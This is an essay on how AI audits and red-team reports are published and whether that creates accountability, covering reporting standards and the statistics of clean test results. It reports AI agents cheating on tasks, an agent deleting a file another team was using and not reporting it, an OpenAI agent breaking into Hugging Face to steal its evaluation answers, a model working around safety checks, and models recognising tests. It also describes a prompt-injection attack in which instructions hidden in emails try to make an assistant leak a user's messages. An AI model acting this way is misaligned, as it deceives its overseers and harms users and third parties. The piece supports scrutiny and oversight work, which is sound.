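# Publishing AI audits and red-team findings: what organisations disclose and whether it holds them to account

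## What are AI audits and red teaming, and how could publishing them create accountability?

Organisations that build AI systems test them for failures and dangers, and outside bodies sometimes test them too. An audit is a structured check of a system, or of an organisation's practices, against stated claims, standards or legal duties. Red teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a system fail or cause harm, so that its developers learn of weaknesses before someone exploits them. Much of this work stays inside the companies, but developers publish some of it in documents released with their models, and outside testers publish some in reports. Supporters of publication hope it will make developers answer for what they build.

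One finding of this kind appeared on 1 December 2026 in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the AI security company runs on new models. One of its benchmarks measures how often an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, cheats to complete an ordinary job. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in 0.8%. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, 2026). In one example, an agent told to free up storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

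Several people could act on that 62.8% figure. A company about to give an agent access to its servers can choose a different model. Google's engineers can look for the cause, but they cannot simply rerun the test because Gray Swan keeps the test items private to stop them leaking into training data. A journalist can ask Google for comment, and a regulator can open an inquiry if a law covers the behaviour. But someone using a product built on Gemini 3.8 Flash may not know which model it runs on. Publication alone does not oblige Google to reply to any of them.

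### Evaluations, audits and red teams

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading developers, uses "evaluation" broadly, for any activity that measures or analyses a model or the organisation behind it. Verification is narrower and confirms whether a particular claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used in training. An audit may involve both, but it is distinguished by what the auditor judges against. The auditor examines records, technology and claims to give assurance that the information is accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. The cheating rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash is an evaluation result with no pass mark. An auditor looking at the same subject might check whether Google ran the tests it describes and acted on the results as its own rules require.

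*Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) describes a 2020 audit that had a clear standard to check against. The computer scientist Christo Wilson and colleagues audited pymetrics, a company whose software screened job applicants. Pymetrics had promised to respect the four-fifths rule in American employment guidelines, under which a selection process looks discriminatory if any group's success rate is below 80% of the most successful group's rate. If 50 of every 100 men get through, for example, at least 40 of every 100 women should. The auditors checked whether pymetrics had programmed its test for this rule correctly, whether the models used demographic data as an input, and whether an attacker or a careless employee could get an unfair model past the checks. Pymetrics passed, with stated qualifications.

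Red teaming has no such fixed standard. A red team changes its prompts as it discovers where a model is weak, whereas a benchmark gives every model the same predetermined prompts so that scores are comparable. *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from Ofcom, the British online-safety regulator, acknowledges that this makes the results of different red-team exercises hard to compare. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces the term to the American military of the 1960s, which used red teams to model Soviet behaviour. It also repeats a warning by earlier writers that red teaming "is not an audit", and that people who treat it as one may share less about their vulnerabilities. This is plausible, since a team that expects to be graded has a reason to hide its weak points.

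The identity of the tester affects both what the tester can look at and who hears the result first.

| Who tests | Usual access | Who sees the result first |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own staff (internal audit or internal red team) | Unreleased models, training records, logs | Managers, who choose what to publish |
| Outsiders whom the developer hires or invites | Whatever the agreement allows, from an ordinary user's interface up to code and staff interviews | Often the developer, under terms the public rarely sees |
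| Outsiders whom nobody invited | The released product and public documents | The outsiders themselves |

*Frontier AI Auditing* explains that a company's staff have access to its systems but lack credibility because they have a stake in the findings, while third parties without that stake usually lack access. A third-party audit, done by an outside body that does not build, sell or run the system, tries to combine access with credibility.

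Some real cases don't fit a single row. Pymetrics employees helped Wilson's team with the code, and the team agreed to give the company 30 days to address any negative findings before publishing them. *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms* (Friedler, Singh and colleagues, 2023) describes an exercise at the DEF CON security conference in August 2023, where eight developers let more than 2,200 members of the public attack their language models. The participants were invited, but they were not really contractors. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, under a written conflict-of-interest policy, but also sells private evaluations to AI developers, as Faisal notes.

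### Accountability as a relationship

In politics and business, "accountability" can mean almost anything admirable. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), complained that the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrow definition that an observer can check. Under this definition, an actor is accountable to a forum when the actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

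The definition excludes actors who volunteer whatever account they like, whenever they like, and those who issue propaganda or address the general public rather than a particular forum. Consequences need only be possible. They can be informal, such as a ruined reputation, and someone other than the forum may impose them. For example, an audit office that uncovers waste usually cannot punish anyone, but a parliament that reads its findings can put pressure on the minister.

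Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, was writing about European public bodies, which parliaments, courts and ombudsmen already oversee. AI developers are mostly private companies, so it is less obvious who their forum is, meaning who they must answer to. Kun applies the definition to AI and adds a final stage, the update. On this view, punishment is only a means of making the system behave better. Kun sometimes treats the AI system itself as the party that must answer. For published audits, it is more useful to treat the company as the actor, since it made the decisions about testing and release and can be fined.

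Even then, an outsider may struggle to find out who inside the company decided what, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. A forum can hold the organisation, its head or the individuals who contributed responsible. In a lawsuit against OpenAI, for example, the Florida Attorney General seeks to hold the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable alongside the company.

The possible forums differ in what they can ask and what they can do about the answer. Users can stop using a product, but Kun considers this a weak remedy where the stakes are high, comparing it to a medieval king telling his barons to leave England if they dislike being plundered. Business customers are better placed because they can ask for test results before they sign a contract. That pressure already works for networking equipment, whose makers pay an independent laboratory to confirm that their products work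 with those of other manufacturers. Investors can withhold money or press the board, and journalists can ask questions in public and make silence embarrassing. Researchers can judge whether a test supports the conclusion drawn from it, provided they have the method.

Regulators and courts are the forums with the power to compel. Bovens regards legal accountability as the least ambiguous kind because courts apply detailed standards, but it can be very slow. Kun recounts how the Houston school district scored its teachers with a proprietary algorithm that influenced dismissals and pay. Neither the teachers nor the district could find out how it calculated a score. The teachers won in court about a decade after the district introduced the algorithm.

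These audiences want different things from a report. A buyer wants a failure rate on tasks like its own, a researcher needs enough detail to repeat the test, and a court needs evidence relevant to a particular duty. The Florida complaint is a small example of how published material helps a litigant. The state alleges OpenAI's public statements on "personal knowledge" and all other matters on "information and belief".

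### From a test to a consequence

Publication can create accountability only if a test produces a finding, the report includes that finding, and the report reaches a reader who can both use it and bring about a consequence.

Accountability can fail at the testing stage, because a test that finds no problems may have missed some. In some of the exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, testers short of time kept returning to the kind of harm that was easiest to produce and left harder ones alone. The DEF CON organisers set 21 challenges in advance, such as getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number. Friedler and colleagues point out that this ruled out finding dangers nobody had thought of. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives rates at which models cheated in its evaluations but treats them as lower bounds, because the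 automated monitor may have missed some cheating.

The findings must then be written up and released. Of the six early red-teaming exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined, including those on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2, only half led to the publication of specific examples of harmful behaviour. One released its full set of 38,961 attacks. Others withheld the specifics as too sensitive, which may have been right, but readers cannot tell whether details were left out from caution or because it suited the developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* raises a similar concern about assessments that draw on a developer's private information, because the developer can influence their timing, their scope and whether they are published. A conclusion that was correct when written can also become misleading within weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them.

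Even when a report is published, its readers have to understand it well enough to act on it. Claude Opus 5.5's cheating rate in the Gray Swan test was 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, so a buyer should not make much of a gap of two or three points between models. The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is large enough to be meaningful. Wording can also be hard to interpret. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported a claim by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had violated California's AI safety law when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The dispute was over a sentence in OpenAI's safety framework, the published rules by which a developer assesses severe risks and decides what to do about them. The Midas Project read the sentence as requiring extra safeguards for a model with high cyber risk. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that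 could also work independently over long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and pointed to the model's system card, the document describing its tests, risks and safeguards.

That exchange met most of Bovens's criteria for accountability. OpenAI published an account of its conduct, the Midas Project questioned and judged it, and OpenAI justified itself. But the Midas Project could not demand the underlying test records or impose a penalty. It could only hope that the state would take an interest or that the publicity would hurt OpenAI.

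A case later in the year went further, with questions coming from officials who could go to court. In July an OpenAI agent under test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to its own safety evaluation. Hugging Face released an interim technical report and Reuters investigated. On 4 August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and counterparts in other states sent OpenAI a letter that drew on both. The coalition had 15 members, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (2026). The technical report they cited came from the victim of the attack rather than from OpenAI. Alabama then opened its own investigation, and OpenAI said it would give the authorities a technical report and publish its findings, as Insurance Journal reported in *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After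 Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

The last step is a change to the system, and a forum can persuade a firm that a change is needed without getting it made. Friedler and colleagues warn that red teaming fails when nobody has set aside the people and money to fix the problems it finds. Ofcom advises firms to keep open the option of cancelling a launch if a model proves too vulnerable, which is hard to do after announcing a release date.

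### Why transparency is not enough

Bovens treats openness as necessary for accountability but not sufficient, because information can be public without any particular forum scrutinising it. Kun writes, "If there is no sanction, then there is no accountability." A developer could publish every test it runs without having to answer to anyone.

Publication might still improve conduct even when few people read the report, because actors who expect a bad review often adjust beforehand. Bovens gives the example of school inspections in the Netherlands and Britain, whose results were published online. There was little sign that many parents acted on the detailed reports, yet head teachers increasingly felt that they had to account for themselves in public. Whether AI developers respond in the same way is an empirical question. The effect depends on developers believing that somebody might read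 the report and be able to act on it. A school whose parents can move their children elsewhere has more reason to believe this than a company whose customers have few alternatives.

Publication can also do harm. Kun relays a warning from Abeba Birhane and colleagues about "audit-washing", in which a powerful organisation uses an audit to appear accountable while nobody gains real power to question it.

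Accountability does not always require publishing the full report. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes giving the public a summary or redacted version and sending the full text to the company's executives and board, and in some cases to regulators. A regulator with the full report may be better able to hold the company to account than the public would be with the shorter version, but the public then has to trust the regulator to act on it.

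### How the documents developed

The documents in which developers now report their tests grew out of the model card, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019. It was a short statement of how a trained model performs in the contexts where people might use it, meant to help them deploy it responsibly. A year later Deborah Raji and colleagues set out a framework for internal audits, in which a company's own staff check a system during development. In Kun's summary, the audit's paperwork included model cards and datasheets recording where training data came from, and auditors and engineers would jointly plan how to fix whatever the audit found. The framework did not depend on anyone outside the company reading these documents.

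General-purpose language models changed what these documents were for. OpenAI issued a system card with GPT-4 in March 2023 that covered dangers and safeguards as well as performance, and other leading developers adopted the form, some under the older name. Governments were also taking an interest in red teaming. Feffer and colleagues count eight mentions of it in the 2023 US executive order on AI. Developers also began to publish safety frameworks and, later, risk reports, which are periodic arguments about how dangerous a company's models are, given its tests and safeguards.

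By October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) had chapters on training, safeguards and monitoring after launch, and misuse of the model for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also covered independent external testing and whether the model could recognise a test and deliberately underperform. Whereas a model card from 2019 described for prospective users what a model was good for, a document like Google's has to support the company's case that it was right to release the model at all, and the company chose most of the evidence itself.

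## What should a published audit or red-team report contain?

Outsiders can check a developer's conclusions only if its report describes the tests in enough detail to show where the evidence might mislead. Feffer and colleagues (2024) found no agreed standard for what a red-team report should include. They suggested that reports cover at least the resources used, whether the exercise met goals set in advance, the fixes that followed, and any other evaluations of the system. Lee (2024), in *No Safety Without Standards*, also wanted developers to disclose how they dealt with the flaws found.

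More detailed proposals followed. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) drew up a checklist of 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's list covers evaluations of any kind and appears in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's industry department, ISED. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, written for the research non-profit FAR.AI, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) propose more narrowly that developers report results both before and after applying safeguards.

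### The system, the scope and the testers

A report should identify the exact version tested and say whether it is the released version. Developers often test an early version and then continue training it, so readers otherwise cannot tell whether the results apply to the product. Under STREAM, a developer that tested only an earlier version must also estimate how the released version's abilities differ. The report should also state the settings used in the tests. ISED's list includes the system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions before the user types anything, and the temperature, which controls how much its answers vary.

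The model may also be only one part of the product. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of an app whose language model exchanges data with a search engine or a weather service. Testing the model alone will not reveal failures that come from those connections.

A report should describe the scope of the testing, including what the testers left out. Otherwise a reader cannot tell whether the testers looked for a risk and did not find it, or never looked. In their 2024 review, Feffer and colleagues recommended naming any significant risk that the team knowingly skipped.

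The report should also include the testers' instructions, because they affect what the testers find. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) took the instructions from five real exercises and rewrote them to target three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. A language model used each version to write 100 attacks, and the researchers ran these against five other models, for a total of 22,500 attacks. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples of harm, and less often when they defined the harm explicitly. Very general and very specific instructions both produced more successes than those in between. The attacker was always an AI model, so the effect on human testers could be larger or smaller. Still, a team that reports few harmful responses may have found so few partly because of its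 instructions.

Readers also need to know who the testers were, what they were qualified to test, who paid them and whether they have other business with the developer. A virologist will find different problems from a crowdworker, and a firm hoping for another contract has a reason to soften its findings. ISED's guide lists conflicts of interest among five minimum disclosures. Some outside testers publish their own rules. SecureBio, for example, which assesses models for biological risks before release, follows principles on independence and transparency that build on a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum.

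How much weight a reader should give to a finding of "no serious problems" depends partly on the testers' access and time, including whether they could switch off the safeguards or question the developer's staff. Among the early exercises Feffer and colleagues reviewed, two involved six or seven months of red teaming before release, while crowdworkers had about 30 to 50 minutes per task. STREAM has a separate criterion for how long the safety team had to consider the results before launch. A team that receives them the night before has little time to act on them.

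### Methods, counts and grading

The same model can score very differently depending on how testers prompt it, which tools they give it and how many tries they allow. If the report omits these details, readers can't tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or a weak test. For full credit under STREAM, a developer must describe its prompts, tools, computing limits and any extra training it used to draw out the model's abilities. It must also indicate how much effort it put into getting past the safeguards, for example in hours.

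Two success rates can look comparable when they measure different things. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a study that reported success rates of 89% and 31% for two methods of attacking Meta's Llama 2. For the first method, the study's researchers generated 392 answers to each harmful request and judged the most promising one, but for the second they generated only one answer. The rates therefore did not support the study's conclusion that the first method was more effective.

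A report must give a denominator for each result and say what it is counting. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) takes an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported a response worse than a standard refusal for 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 responses, but did not report how many of those were harmful. Readers of the card therefore cannot calculate how often a response was harmful, which is the rate that matters most to users.

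A person or program must also decide which responses count as harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine two models that each respond harmfully to half of all attacks, and an automated grader that is right 80% of the time on both. The grader could still give one model a rate of 60% and the other 46% if it tends to raise false alarms on the first and miss harm on the second. A report should therefore give the grader's error rates separately for each model. It should also define harm and show some examples, because one published set of "harmful" prompts included a request for tips on using adult dating apps.

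### Results before and after safeguards

Pre-mitigation tests show what a model could do for an attacker who got past its safeguards or stole a copy without them. Post-mitigation tests show whether those safeguards work. Readers need both kinds of result to judge how well the released product resists misuse and how bad a failure would be.

Bowen and colleagues at FAR.AI illustrated this with four models prominent in early 2025. They measured each model's knowledge of potentially dangerous chemistry with test questions, then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a weapon might make. OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro both complied with fewer than 15% of the dangerous requests, so they looked equally safe on that measure. But o1 had answered 70 to 75% of the knowledge questions correctly and Gemini about 45%, so a failure of o1's safeguards would have given an attacker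 more help. OpenAI's GPT-4o knew about as much as o1 and complied with half of the requests. The researchers had no access to the models without safeguards, so they used the knowledge test as a stand-in for what those versions could do, and they offered the exercise only as an illustration.

Switching off the safeguards does not always reveal a model's full ability. McCaslin and colleagues point out that models with safeguards have sometimes scored higher than versions without them, possibly because the extra training that stops a model refusing also makes it less capable. This is another reason to publish scores both with and without safeguards.

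### Thresholds, fixes and gaps

A score of 60% on a biology test is hard to interpret unless the developer says what score would be worrying. STREAM's criteria cover which scores would count as strong evidence that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability, and whether the developer chose those scores before running the test. In STREAM's sample wording, a developer registers in advance that a score below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, would be strong evidence against expert laboratory skills. A higher score would call for more testing. Unless the developer sets the threshold beforehand, readers cannot rule out that a company facing a launch date saw the score and then decided it was acceptable.

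In a statement on Llama 3.1 that Bowen and colleagues criticise, Meta said it had "not detected a meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities", but it did not say how large an uplift would have been meaningful. Nobody outside the company could therefore tell what result would have changed its conclusion.

Each score needs a confidence interval, as in Gray Swan's results, so that readers do not make too much of small differences between scores. In ISED's example, 83 correct answers out of 100 give a 95% interval of 74% to 89%.

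A report should also describe the problems that remain and any serious disagreement about what the results mean. STREAM includes a criterion for this, and its sample text describes how a company settled the matter after three of eight team members disagreed with the risk rating. If a report gives only the majority's conclusion, readers cannot tell whether the decision was close.

For each problem found, the report should describe what the developer changed and whether the testers tried again afterwards. Every case in the 2024 review by Feffer and colleagues turned up harmful or risky behaviour, but the developers often gave too little detail to show whether they had dealt with it. The retest should include new attacks on the same weakness, because the developer may have only taught the model to refuse the original prompts.

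If a developer removes details that could help an attacker, it should mark each redaction in the report, give the reason and say who has seen the full text. Readers may assume the report is complete if redactions are not marked.

### Where the proposals disagree

The main disagreement is over how much detail the public should get. Bowen and colleagues encourage companies to publish raw scores, but would accept, as a minimum, a statement of whether the model exceeded a danger threshold set in advance. A developer could meet that minimum in one sentence and still fail most of STREAM's criteria. Such a sentence would reveal little to attackers, but readers would have to trust both the threshold and the test.

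The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025), the industry's own proposal for reporting tests of biological risk, limits in-depth evaluation methods to trusted networks and keeps specific vulnerabilities private. STREAM makes much more of the method public. It lets a developer withhold sensitive details without losing credit if an independent body, such as a government AI institute, receives them and confirms this in the report. STREAM's approach seems better because the public at least learns that somebody outside the company has checked.

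ISED's guide and STREAM differ on how strict the format should be. STREAM gives a report one point, half a point or nothing on each criterion, because McCaslin and colleagues wanted different readers to give it the same marks. They consider a report insufficient for independent scrutiny unless it fully satisfies every criterion that applies. ISED's guide warns that too rigid an approach encourages gaming. This is a fair worry, and McCaslin and colleagues accept that a company could report a badly designed test perfectly. But a fixed list makes omissions easy to spot. A reader comparing five companies will notice a blank beside "number of test items" far sooner than a sentence missing from forty pages of prose.

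FAR.AI's proposal would also oblige companies to run particular tests, which STREAM does not. Under STREAM, a developer that tested only the version with safeguards can still receive full marks if it says so and explains why. Neither proposal has a general requirement to disclose who paid the testers, though the Canadian list covers this under conflicts of interest. None of the three includes retests after a fix.

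They are also an imperfect fit for red teaming. STREAM says it is not sufficient for red-team exercises. The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), the network of government AI institutes that includes Canada's, focuses on automated evaluations, most of which test capability. Red-team results need extra care, particularly when the team finds nothing.

### What it means to find nothing

Red teaming can prove that a weakness exists, as CSET puts it, but cannot guarantee that none does. If a tester gets a model to reveal a stored credit card number and a colleague can repeat the result, the weakness is real, however many other attempts failed. A failed attempt shows only that one approach did not work on one version of the model under one set of conditions, and another tester may think of one that does.

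Failed attempts are still evidence, and in a simplified case we can calculate how much. Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts, each with the same unknown chance *p* of success, and none succeeds. The probability of that result is (1 − *p*)^300. If *p* were 1%, this would be 0.99^300, or about 5%, and it would be lower if *p* were higher. Statisticians therefore call 1% the 95% upper bound on *p*. A shortcut called the rule of three approximates this bound as 3/*n* when there are no successes in *n* attempts, which here gives 3/300.

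If a model passes all 300 attempts in a test, the highest failure rate that remains reasonably plausible is about 1%. The true rate could be far lower or even zero. But a 1% rate would matter a great deal if attackers could keep trying. The chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, in 100 attempts, and 98% in 392, the number in the Llama 2 study. So a model could pass all 300 attempts and still have a weakness that an attacker would probably find within the next 100.

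Repetition has a large effect in practice too. An earlier study found that a small version of Llama 2 complied with 31% of 160 supposedly harmful prompts when given each one once. Chouldechova and colleagues gave it each prompt 50 times, at a setting that made its answers vary widely, and got at least one compliant answer for 83% of the prompts. Their grader was not identical to the original one, so the gap is approximate.

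A test that finds nothing is weaker evidence of safety when the harm is rarer. The table uses the same formula to show the probability that a test finds nothing even though the weakness exists.

| Independent attempts | True rate 1 in 100 | True rate 1 in 1,000 | True rate 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 5% | 74% | 97% |
| 2,100 | under 0.1% | 12% | 81% |
| 10,000 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 37% |

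The largest of the eight published test sets that Kaur examined had 2,100 items. Kaur nevertheless argues that critics go too far when they call such tests worthless. A run of 520 prompts with no harmful responses multiplies the odds that a model's harm rate is 0.5% rather than 1% by about 14, but it multiplies the odds that the rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1% by only 1.3. For a catastrophic harm that might occur once in 100,000 attempts, a developer would need about 300,000 clean trials to keep the chance of a false pass below 5%. In such cases, Kaur advises developers to admit that a clean test cannot settle the matter and to publish whatever other evidence they are relying on.

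### Why real red teaming does not fit the formula

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, so the outcome of one doesn't change the odds of the next. Red teaming breaks this assumption because testers base each new prompt on how the model answered the last. Kaur therefore treats an expert's whole campaign as a single trial, even if it includes 100 prompts. A second trial requires a different tester who starts without knowing what the first one learned. If three experts make 100 linked attempts each, the sample size is three, and the rule of three no longer gives a useful bound.

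Automated tests have a similar problem, because testers often produce hundreds of prompts by varying a few templates. Suppose the 300 attempts came from 12 templates with 25 variants each, and results within a template had a modest correlation of 0.1. The standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + (25 − 1) × 0.1, or 3.4, which leaves the equivalent of about 88 independent attempts. The upper bound rises from 1% to roughly 3.4%. This adjustment is rough, and Kaur recommends more exact methods for a published figure.

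The formula also assumes that the attempts are representative of what the model will face after release. Kaur compared two widely used sets of adversarial prompts with 9,089 real user queries. The test prompts resembled each other about three times as closely as they resembled the real ones. Ordinary users are not attackers, though, and there is no large public collection of real attacks to use for comparison. A 1% success rate in a red-team exercise could greatly overstate the danger in everyday use. It could also understate what a determined attacker would achieve, since an attacker chooses prompts deliberately and will reuse whatever works. A model may also recognise the test and behave better than usual.

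To make a failed red-team campaign more informative, Kaur suggests first giving the team a model known to have the weakness and recording how often they find it. Suppose, for illustration, that a team succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptably safe ones. If it then fails against a new model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine, because failure is nine times as likely against an acceptable model as against an unsafe one. If the team instead succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones, its failure reduces the odds by a factor of only 1.5. The success rate against acceptable models is hard to measure because it requires models that everyone agrees are safe enough. But developers often have suitable reference models already, and according to Kaur they almost never publish how their red teams performed on them.

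### The same finding, written twice

The following example is invented. A company called Larkfield sells an email assistant and publishes this paragraph at its launch:

> Independent experts red-teamed Larkfield Mail extensively for privacy risks before release. They found no significant unresolved concerns, and we strengthened our safeguards in response to their feedback.

Larkfield could probably defend every word of it. A business deciding whether to let the assistant read its staff's email would learn almost nothing. Here is a version it could use:

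> Orrin Security tested build 412 of Larkfield Mail from 3 to 14 August 2026. Build 430, which we released on 1 September, differs only in a fix made after this test. The testers hid instructions in incoming emails to try to make the assistant send a user's private messages to a stranger. They used only English text and did not test attachments or calendar invitations. We paid Orrin a fixed fee, and it has no other contract with us. Four testers worked for ten days. They could switch off the safeguards but did not have our source code. They wrote 60 attacks, revising them as they learned what worked, and ran each one five times. We count an attack as successful if it worked at least once. With the safeguards off, 21 attacks succeeded. With them on, 3 did (5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 1% to 14%), in 6 of 300 runs. The interval assumes independent attacks, which these were not, and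 it does not predict how often a real attacker would succeed. On 28 July we had agreed with Orrin to postpone the launch if more than one attack got past the safeguards, so we postponed it by two weeks. From 24 to 26 August, Orrin reran the 60 attacks on build 430 with the safeguards on, and none succeeded. It also wrote 40 new attacks, and one succeeded in one of five runs. We have not yet fixed that weakness. One successful attack was within our limit, but one tester thought we should delay the launch further. Until we have a fix, we advise customers to turn on the setting that asks users to approve any message to a new recipient. We have removed the wording of the attacks because one of them still works. Orrin holds the full results and confirms that leaving out the wording does not change these conclusions.

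## How well do AI developers report their own tests?

The leading developers publish far more about their tests than Larkfield did in its first version. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, has more than 200 pages, including about 40 on ordinary abilities such as coding and 27 on the model's welfare. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from 17 November, has a separate web page for each topic. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews the cards for major releases, skips much of this material. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), he explains that many things have to be in a card "in case something goes wrong" but look exactly as anyone would expect. A card's length is therefore a poor guide to whether outsiders can check the results that matter.

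### How the documents fit together

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets thresholds for catastrophic risk and commits the company to test its models against them and publish the findings. One threshold, CB-1, covers a model that could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. Another, CB-2, covers a model that could replace the experts whose shortage limits the development of new weapons. A model's system card reports the tests and the verdict. Anthropic judged in September that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and admitted to "some uncertainty" about this.

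Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the danger from the company's models more generally and discusses some unreleased ones. A system card comes out with a product, so a model that only Anthropic's staff use might otherwise appear in no public document. The section on misalignment, the risk that models pursue aims their developers did not intend, makes eight numbered claims. The third is that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour that Anthropic has failed to notice is "very unlikely". Four lines of evidence support this claim: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of how the company trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. Based on any one of these, Anthropic concludes only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

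The conclusion is therefore stronger than any single line of evidence for it. This is reasonable if the four lines of evidence are independent, but less so if one fault could weaken several of them. Anthropic's list of limitations includes one possible fault of this kind, conceding that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. The public can read only a redacted version of the report, but the evaluation group METR had access to more material when it reviewed the misalignment section.

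Readers often need both documents. In the September card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributed this to greater uncertainty after models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests, and referred readers to the August report for the reasoning.

Google splits its reporting between a framework, safety reports and model cards. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines the levels of ability at which a model could pose severe risks without extra safeguards, and describes how the company will detect them and respond. Google has issued four versions of the framework since May 2024. Most of the evidence is in the safety reports, which give the full results for Google DeepMind's leading models. The model cards summarise those results. *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), for example, aims only to give "essential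 information" on limitations, safeguards and safety performance.

OpenAI puts its risk ratings in the system card. It rated both GPT-6.2 models, Astra and Sol, Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, but rated only Astra High for AI self-improvement, as EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). The card lists the tests behind each biological rating separately from "additional informational assessments". This is useful because readers can see which results could have changed the rating.

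### What individual results leave out

Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026 for approved organisations in biomedical research and cybersecurity. Fable 5.2, the public version, is the same model with stronger safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). People used the model on two demanding research tasks, one on viruses that infect bacteria and one on rare earths, to help decide whether it had reached CB-2.

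Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the system card's results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Of the 16 participants on the virus task, 13 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of the 16 on the other task. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days. The equivalent figure for Claude Opus 5.5, released a few weeks earlier, was 8.4 days. But no report had yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model often overestimated how new its ideas were.

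Anthropic reported these results well in several ways, giving denominators, comparing the model with an earlier one and including evidence on both sides. But graders and participants only estimated what people could have done unaided, which is weaker evidence than having a second group attempt the same tasks without the model. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2 but wants to know what higher number would have crossed the threshold. The estimated time saved nearly doubled between the two models while the rating stayed the same, and readers cannot tell whether an estimate of 30 days would have changed the rating.

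Outsiders can dispute a company's conclusions more precisely when the company names a figure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the company's internal measures did not show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of development. When Anthropic later decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, Mowshowitz objected, citing METR's estimate that AI was already speeding up such work inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly 3. The two sides still disagree about the size of the speedup.

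Developers sometimes set a threshold for a test and then discount the result. Anthropic measured how well a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run a simulated influence campaign. The model scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its second threshold for harmful manipulation, but Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy to separate strong models and its targets were simulated people. Both criticisms are fair, but Anthropic knew beforehand that the targets were simulated, so it is unclear why it attached a threshold to this test. Readers can raise this problem only because Anthropic disclosed the result.

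Anthropic gives another figure without a total. While monitoring its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, the company caught the model working around safety checks to finish a task. It reports in its summary that this happened in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single responses from the model). That would allow almost 100 cases in a million completions or almost 10,000 in 100 million.

Anthropic also reports how often its models seem to recognise a test. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity reviews transcripts from an automated audit of the model's behaviour, and a judge scores them from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model treated the situation as a test and this influenced a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

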